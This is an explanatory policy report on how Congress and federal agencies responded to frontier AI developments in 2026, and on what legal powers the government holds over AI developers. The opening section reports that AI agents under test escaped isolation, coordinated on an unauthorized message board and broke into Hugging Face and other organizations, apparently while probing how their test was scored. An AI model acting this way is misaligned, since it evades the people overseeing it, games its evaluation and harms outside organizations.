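Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and code. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and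 collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into three other organizations during tests, and that it had not noticed for months.

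The attack meets most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed an identifiable company, and it suggested that greater harm could follow. But the public learned the full story in stages. Hugging Face reported a break-in before the public knew who was behind it, and the detailed accounts appeared six weeks later, while Congress was in recess.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months there, giving up his shares. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). In a post on X he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Two Anthropic researchers who had not resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction.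 Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, says Coxon's post started the frenzy that followed. Employees of AI developers also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September, urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all agreed. In a study Signé cites, Khanal and colleagues call companies in this position "super policy entrepreneurs", which can draw attention to a problem, offer themselves as its solution and lobby for the result. Amodei's essay might have been self-interested in this way, but a general slowdown would also have cost his company sales.

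### Which of these moved Congress

The dates help to separate the causes. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) gives several of the dates in the table.

| Date | Step in Congress | Connection with the events |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduce a bill requiring a way to shut AI systems down | A week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, though they may have started drafting earlier |
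| 10 August | 19 House Democrats ask for hearings with the heads of AI companies | They name the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Five days before Coxon's post |
| 9 September | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) announce a bill on AI agents | The day after Coxon's post, but they name the Hugging Face attack |
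| 9 September | Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) calls for a special session on AI | The day after Coxon's post |
| 14 September | Chuck Schumer demands a classified briefing for all senators | Two days after Amodei's essay |

The attack had clearly influenced some House members before Coxon wrote anything. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, on 10 August. They gave the break-ins as a reason for immediate hearings and called them a possible "canary in the coal mine". Their stated reason is better evidence of the attack's influence than the timing alone. But all 19 signatories belonged to the minority party and could not schedule a hearing themselves. They also had other complaints about AI, including job losses.

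Coxon's warning is the more likely cause of the surge in September. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* also reports that concern rose sharply in both parties after it. Congress was still in recess that week, so the burst of proposals did not result simply from members returning to work. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the article, thought the warning had such an effect because most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher. This can only be part of the explanation, since AI researchers had testified to the Senate about catastrophic risk in 2023.

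Some of the politicians' ideas did not come from Coxon. According to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), Sanders had already announced his ban when he cited Coxon's statement as the reason for it on 9 September. Gottheimer and Lawler made their announcement the day after Coxon's post but gave the July attack as their reason. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told Altman the same week that his subcommittee was investigating the attack. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, also connects proposals from both parties with the summer's incidents. Most likely the attack gave members something specific to investigate and legislate about, while Coxon drew attention to what they would do. This fits the research on accumulated experience, but it is an inference. METR's findings were also only two weeks old, and the election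 was eight weeks away.

Amodei's essay came too late to have started the surge, but it helped draw out opponents. Johnson said on 13 September that emergency legislation would lose the race with China. The next day Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He signed a voluntary accord with the companies two weeks later. There is little sign that the employees' letter moved Congress by itself, since the news accounts traced the alarm to Coxon. Not every Democrat shared that alarm, and one senior committee member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

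### The window narrows and reopens

The decision window was much harder to open. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. By 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone. By 29 September the negotiations had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) identified only one measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election, a fairly weak one on the electricity costs of AI.

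The House had only four working days before its election break, and its Republican leaders did not want a broad AI bill. Members who wanted to act favored very different measures, from reporting rules to a permanent ban. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had recognized the problem but did not yet have an agreed policy or the political support to pass one.

The election changed the politics stream. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. Committee jurisdiction then became an obstacle again. Several Democrats wanted a select committee on AI, which would take the subject away from the committees that now share it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Ted Cruz,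 the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", though he also hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk. The dispute fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, because whoever controls the committee will have a large say in whether AI is treated mainly as a question of commerce, security or survival.

### Counting concern in Congress

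Three attempts to measure what members think produced very different pictures, largely because they measured different things.

For *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), Zephaniah Roe used Anthropic's Claude to find public statements on AI by every member of Congress, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score them. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, while Claude found no substantial statements from 151. Roe's list contains ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent, so awareness of AGI did not follow party lines. But Roe described six of the ten Republicans, and only one of the Democrats, as wholly or mostly concerned with losing a race to China. The members most worried about extinction were mainly Democrats. Roe checked many quotations and some scores by hand, and warned that the scores were noisy.

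*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), a larger count published on 19 November, found that 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress had made statements that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude again did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator but examined the House less thoroughly.

Roe counted members who take AGI seriously, while Amram counted members who take catastrophe seriously, and an election came between the two, so the counts don't show that concern grew eightfold in ten months. A politician can also earn a good grade with a single statement made when everyone was asking about Coxon. Still, grading alone is unlikely to explain a change this large, and the change matches the reports from September.

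The NOTUS survey measured general attitudes to AI. NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by hand, using their statements and bills, and then emailed every member to check. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were broadly positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were broadly critical. After the emails, NOTUS moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" because their staff objected that their views were more nuanced. The survey is a poor guide to fear of extinction because it also counts members who object to data centers or fake images as critical.

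All three rate people rather than count words. Political scientists more often track attention through the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. DeLeo and colleagues did this for epidemics, counting entries on diseases such as Ebola and COVID-19 in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. A similar count of entries mentioning "superintelligence" or "extinction" could show whether attention rose after the July attack or only after Coxon's September post.

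### How far AI advances while Congress works

Even a quick law from Congress in response to the July attack would realistically take at least about six months. Congress is unlikely to pass one in the session that runs until 3 January, since John Kennedy, a Republican senator with his own AI bill, has said that passing an AI bill then would probably be impossible. The earliest realistic date is therefore January 2027, which assumes that the new Congress passes a bill almost immediately, Trump signs it and it takes effect at once.

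The length of the tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, or grown about 2.8-fold every six months (2^1.5). The table assumes that this trend continues and that the level in July is 16 hours, METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Course of the law | In force | Months after the attack | Growth in task length | Task length reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
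| The new Congress acts at once | January 2027 | 6 | 2.8 times | 45 hours |
| As fast as the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez | December 2027 | 17 | 19 times | 300 hours |
| Passed in July 2027, with a year to write detailed rules | July 2028 | 24 | 64 times | 1,000 hours |

A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person. If the doubling time went back to seven months, growth would be about 1.8 times by January 2027 and 11 times by July 2028. The figures also don't measure danger directly, because a model that can work twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful.

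The January date is a limit rather than a forecast. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), both the scope and the timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members had not agreed whether a federal law should override state laws. How much the delay matters will depend partly on how Congress writes the law. A list of tests designed for the models of July 2026 might be out of date by the time the law takes effect, but a duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism would apply to whatever models exist then.

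## Powers the US government holds over AI developers

In 2026, the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Anthropic's models in military work, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Both relied on laws Congress had written for other purposes. No federal statute specifically regulates frontier AI, so officials who want to control a developer have to find an existing power that applies.

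The table lists the main ones, from the mildest to the strongest.

| Power | Legal basis | Who uses it | How fast | What it can compel | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Agreements with companies; executive order of June 2026 | Commerce Department, National Security Agency | Weeks | Nothing | The company's refusal |
| Procurement bans | 41 U.S.C. 4713; 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Heads of agencies; defense secretary | Days | Contractors must drop a supplier from covered work | Courts; a narrower statute |
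| Reporting demands | Defense Production Act; Federal Trade Commission Act | President; the commission | Weeks | Documents and written answers | Courts, if the demand is too broad |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | Hours | A licence before foreigners get controlled technology | A ruling that no export took place; a new statute |
| Classification | Executive order of 2009; Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | President and officials he names | At once | Secrecy for government information and nuclear weapons data | Courts, though they rarely overrule it |
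| Invention secrecy | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Patent office, at a defense agency's request | Months | Secrecy for an invention in a patent application | Appeal to the commerce secretary |
| Production orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | President and agencies he names | Days | Priority for government orders | Courts; Congress letting the Act expire |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | President | A day | A halt to transactions with a foreign interest | Courts; a resolution of Congress |

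### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). CAISI cannot block a release, and a company can decline to take part.

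Trump extended this approach with an executive order on 2 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release; the administration had considered 90. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warned that companies might feel unable to refuse, because refusing could hurt their reputations and attract national security scrutiny.

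The warning soon looked justified. At a House hearing in July, the Democrat Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they ignored the order's procedure. The same month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organizations got new models early, as developers had previously done themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, a request OpenAI could legally have ignored. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

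Officials had until 1 August to write the details of the voluntary framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Three days before the deadline, they were reportedly close to a final version, but it was still unclear which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

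Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April, before any of this. It considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release, so it gave access to a handful of chosen partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. No federal law required the company to include a government agency or let officials choose the partners. Had the June order been in force, officials could have examined the model first, but only if Anthropic agreed.

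The voluntary accord of September works in a similar way. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to aim to have an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the announcement gives no agency the power to act on their findings.

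### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, the government can set terms and buy elsewhere if a supplier rejects them. It can also label a supplier a risk to its supply chain, which stops other contractors from using that supplier's products in government work. The Pentagon used both powers on Anthropic.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers, and that July it gave Anthropic a $200 million contract. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack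 targets without a person involved. The Pentagon wanted assurance that the software would work when commanders needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label his company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. The Pentagon carried out only the first threat. On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices, each under a different law. Contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their military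 work, although they could use it elsewhere. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive such a label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge the label under each law in a different court. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the label under that law unlawful and found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

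The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under that law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since the company builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use them to block authorized military work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing restrictions it had been honest about. Republican presidents nominated all three judges, so their disagreement did not follow party lines.

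The ruling does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude, and it may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

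Even if the Pentagon wins, procurement gives it limited control over a company approaching AGI. A ban takes away revenue, but the company can still train models and sell them to everyone else. In this case, the Pentagon was also trying to make a developer loosen its safeguards, while an official worried about loss of control would usually want tighter ones.

### Demands for information

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to provide information the government needs to carry out the Act. Biden's 2023 order based its reporting requirement on this power. The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to answer detailed questions about its business, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas.

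Officials can use these powers to obtain many documents from developers, but they have to know what to ask for. Since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, developers have had no general federal duty to tell anyone that a model has acquired a dangerous ability.

### Export controls and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence before sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

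On 12 June, a US government directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected customers. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

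The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said it had received only verbal evidence. Rasser notes that nobody outside the government knows whether a third party checked Amazon's claim.

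The Commerce Department was therefore directly responsible for the suspension. CAISI's role is less certain. Kessler told the House hearing that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call, but when members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licences, but they did not have to approve the letter, and Kessler confirmed that they had not reviewed it.

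Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could answer that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. But under the department's rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though an expert may be able to reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

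In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal basis for blocking a model under export controls was at least plausible. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop controlled items, so some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building a tool for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking the whole model only if its safeguards could not stop those answers. He also pointed out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

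No court settled the question before the suspension ended. A bipartisan group of House members demanded a legal justification on 18 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls*, and Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on 23 June. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted its restrictions on 30 June after a security review. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Had the case continued, Legion would generally have had to show that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action.

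Export rules can also change much faster than ordinary regulations. On 16 November BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries (Katten, 2026, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*). The same rule deleted the export control list's only entry for model weights, which came from a Biden-era regulation that the Commerce Department had already stopped enforcing (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Controls In The Cloud*). To stop an American developer from sending its weights abroad, officials would probably need another letter or a new rule, and a later administration could reverse either one just as fast.

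### Classification and invention secrecy

Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A president therefore cannot simply classify a private company's research. An AI developer's methods would qualify if it created them under a government contract that required secrecy.

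Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order blocking the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case a few months later, after another publication printed similar material. The Act could apply to a model that produces bomb designs, but it doesn't regulate models' general capabilities.

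The Invention Secrecy Act lets the patent office, at a defense agency's request, withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed. The inventor can claim compensation, and a person who violates an order can go to prison for up to two years. But the process begins with a patent application, so a frontier developer can avoid it by keeping its training methods as trade secrets.

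### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones. A company that receives a priority order generally has to fill it first. In 2020 Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. He or a successor could use it to get the government computing power or access to a model before other customers.

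It is less clear that the government could use the Act to force Anthropic to remove Claude's safeguards, as the Pentagon reportedly threatened to do. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that a model retrained without its safeguards is a different product. No court has decided this, because the Pentagon never issued the order.

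The Defense Production Act would be an awkward way to stop AI research. It lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which might include data center space, but presidents have rarely used that power. A judge would probably ask how taking computers away from a developer served national defense if the military did not need them. Most of the Act is temporary, so Congress can end these powers by declining to renew them. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a priority order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

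### Emergency economic powers

Bernie Sanders wants the government to treat AI as a national emergency. If the president formally declared one, he would gain only the powers that Congress has attached to emergencies in particular statutes. The broadest of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only to deal with an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He could stop a developer from serving customers in China or accepting money from a foreign fund, but the Act gives him little control over an American company that trains a model on its own computers in Texas.

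Harvard Law Review identifies another limit, a provision that protects "informational materials" such as books and films. A court might decide that it also protects a model's answers. Judges have also become less willing to read the Act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. Rasser says the decision relied heavily on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion used the same doctrine in its lawsuit over Fable.

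Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it.

### What needs a new law

A general licensing system for AI models would need a statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued in June that the administration had in effect created one, because developers now needed its permission to release a frontier model. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, but the legal power is narrower. If a developer kept a model inside the United States and let only citizens and permanent residents use it, the department would have no export to license. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress will have to write standards and a process if the government wants to control whether frontier models are available.

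No existing law lets the president order all developers to stop training models above some level of capability. He can ask them to stop, and can make it harder to continue. A letter barring foreign nationals from working with a developer's weights could badly disrupt its research, because these companies employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warned that it could also exclude the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

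Taking a company into public ownership without its consent would also require an act of Congress. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, by six votes to three, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Congress could authorize the takeover of an AI developer, but the government would have to pay the owners fair compensation. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that would be a large part of the federal budget. The president has more freedom if the owners agree and he can find the money. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants that Congress had already funded. Some analysts argue that many smaller controls could add up to nationalization without a change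 of ownership.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that in early 2027 a developer tells the White House that its newest model can do research without human direction. The model chooses experiments, runs them and uses the results to improve its successor. The company has not released the model or set a release date. This case is hypothetical, but the automated researcher that OpenAI plans to build would be similar.

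| Time | What officials could lawfully do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Ask the company to pause; ask for access so that CAISI can test the model; send a letter barring foreign nationals from the weights; declare an emergency and block particular foreign transactions | The company can refuse the requests; the letter does not affect American staff; the emergency needs a foreign threat |
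| A month | Finish a first round of tests; demand written answers under the Defense Production Act; place a priority order for access or computing power; agree a contract under which joint work is secret; issue an export rule on weights | Testers may not know what to look for; the company may sue over the orders; the contract needs its consent |
| A year | Write ordinary regulations under existing statutes; enforce a licensing or pause law if Congress passes one; buy a stake if Congress provides the money | Existing statutes fit poorly; the president and both chambers have to agree on a new one |

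The export letter would have a stronger legal basis here than it had against Fable, because a researcher inside the company may work directly with the model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case of controlled technology. Fable's customers never received its weights. The letter would still allow the American staff and the model to continue working.

The June 2026 executive order, however, might not apply. The NSA designates models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a model could be an excellent AI researcher without being exceptional at hacking. The 30 days of government access also come before a release, and this company has not planned one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarizes a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials and experts, recommends that the government watch for systems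 that can automate research, a test the order does not use.

Officials would have the most influence if the company wanted their help, for example to protect its model weights from foreign spies. The company might then accept testers and a classified contract within days. If it told the White House only as a courtesy and continued its research, nobody could lawfully order its American employees to stop unless Congress first passed a law.

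### Staff, information and lawsuits

CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser puts that at around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. A single urgent evaluation could occupy much of the present staff, and two developers might make similar announcements in the same month. Participants in the September 2025 meeting found no robust plans for such a case either, and thought that the government's work on AI was fragmented and mostly concerned with existing systems.

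Even with more staff, officials would still depend on companies for information. In the hypothetical case, the White House knows about the model only because the developer chose to disclose it. The developer might exaggerate to impress investors, or understate the model's independence to avoid interference. The Fable case began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power, and sells its own AI models. Officials need enough access to check such claims themselves, and they currently get it by agreement.

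Lawsuits have so far constrained the government less than their number might suggest. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's ban while it considered the case, and the ban had been in force for more than six months when the court ruled in September. The Fable suspension lasted only 18 days and ended before any court had judged it. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted about eight weeks. An unlawful order could therefore still give officials several weeks to test a model or ask Congress for a proper law. A company eager to resume work might settle, as Anthropic did over Fable, and leave the legal question open for the next developer.

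## Forecasts and war games of government control

American officials have many partial ways to control an AI developer, but no general power to take one over or stop its research. Forecasters disagree about how far officials would go if AGI seemed close. Some expect a single state-led project, while others expect controls to accumulate slowly or companies to keep developing AI under government supervision. Researchers have also asked officials and experts to act out an AGI crisis in war games.

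### Rival forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not protect its secrets from Chinese spies, and that the government would not leave decisions about superintelligence to a company's chief executive. But he thought companies might join the project through defense contracts or nominally voluntary agreements, so that shareholders could keep their shares while the government was in charge.

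The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI was also less radical than it sounded. The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI its highest priority rating for defense orders. The government would become a very important customer of these companies but would not own them. Even the original Manhattan Project relied on companies such as DuPont to build and run its plants, though the government owned them.

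The idea of soft nationalization began in 2024 as an objection to such comparisons. Its proponents predict that the United States will gain control over AI developers through many separate measures as its security worries grow, and will turn to full public ownership only as a last resort. Their thirteen groups of measures include monitoring a developer's daily work, vetting its staff, restricting its customers and buying its shares. In their example of the strongest response, set in 2035, the government takes over a biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, but leaves the large AI companies in private hands. They also predict that the United States will not slow its AI development unless rivals such as China agree to do the same.

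A more confident forecast, from early 2025, is that governments will take control of AGI before it becomes superintelligence. National security officials monitor the balance of power, so they should recognize how AGI could affect it before most elected politicians do. They might begin by informally asking a developer to keep them updated. The developer would probably agree, because refusing could lead to a formal investigation. Officials could then tighten their control as AGI came closer. The forecast leaves open whether they would act soon enough to limit the number of AGI projects. It also relies on a broad reading of the laws on military technology, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5 has since shown how uncertain such readings are.

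The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers private development. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI, sell shares to investors around the world and follow safety rules set by their home government. That government could block a dangerous product or stop development until a company met its standards. It would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force out foreign shareholders. This is a proposal rather than a forecast, but Bostrom thinks the situation in mid-2025 already roughly resembled it.

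Bostrom's case is mainly practical. Property law and stock markets already exist, whereas an international AGI organization might take years to set up. Rival countries would also have less reason to sabotage a company if they owned part of it. He adds an argument about fairness based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national AGI project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. But the gap is small, and both figures describe extreme inequality. An ordinary shareholder may also have very little influence, especially if founders hold shares with extra votes.

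Bostrom admits that governments might not leave such companies alone. An AGI company could earn enormous profits, employ few people and put many others out of work, which would make it a tempting political target. If AI advanced too fast for ordinary rule-making, officials might need to work inside the company or become its partners, and private development would then be hard to distinguish from soft nationalization.

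### Whether fear would remove the obstacles

Proponents of soft nationalization give several reasons why a full takeover is unlikely. American policymakers generally favour private competition, and shareholders would sue. Google and Meta have also built AI research so deeply into their other businesses that the government would struggle to separate it. Many versions of a full takeover would include Nvidia, which was already worth about $3 trillion in 2024.

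A critic replied that these reasons apply to a normal technology. If officials came to believe that superintelligence would decide the future of civilization, the critic argued, they would find a way around the legal and economic problems and impose full nationalization or its practical equivalent. The proponents answered that officials mostly want control over particular things, such as cyberweapons and sales to China, and can get it without owning a company. They also expected officials to spend two to five years trying weaker measures before deciding whether they needed a takeover.

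American history partly supports the critic. In December 1917 Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, took over the railroads to move troops and supplies for the First World War, and the government ran them until 1920. In September 2008 the administration of George W. Bush, a Republican who favoured free markets, took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac less than six weeks after he signed a law allowing it. Nine days later the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue the insurer AIG in return for nearly 80% of the company. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had lacked the authority to take the shares but awarded the shareholders nothing, and an appeals court later rejected their claim.

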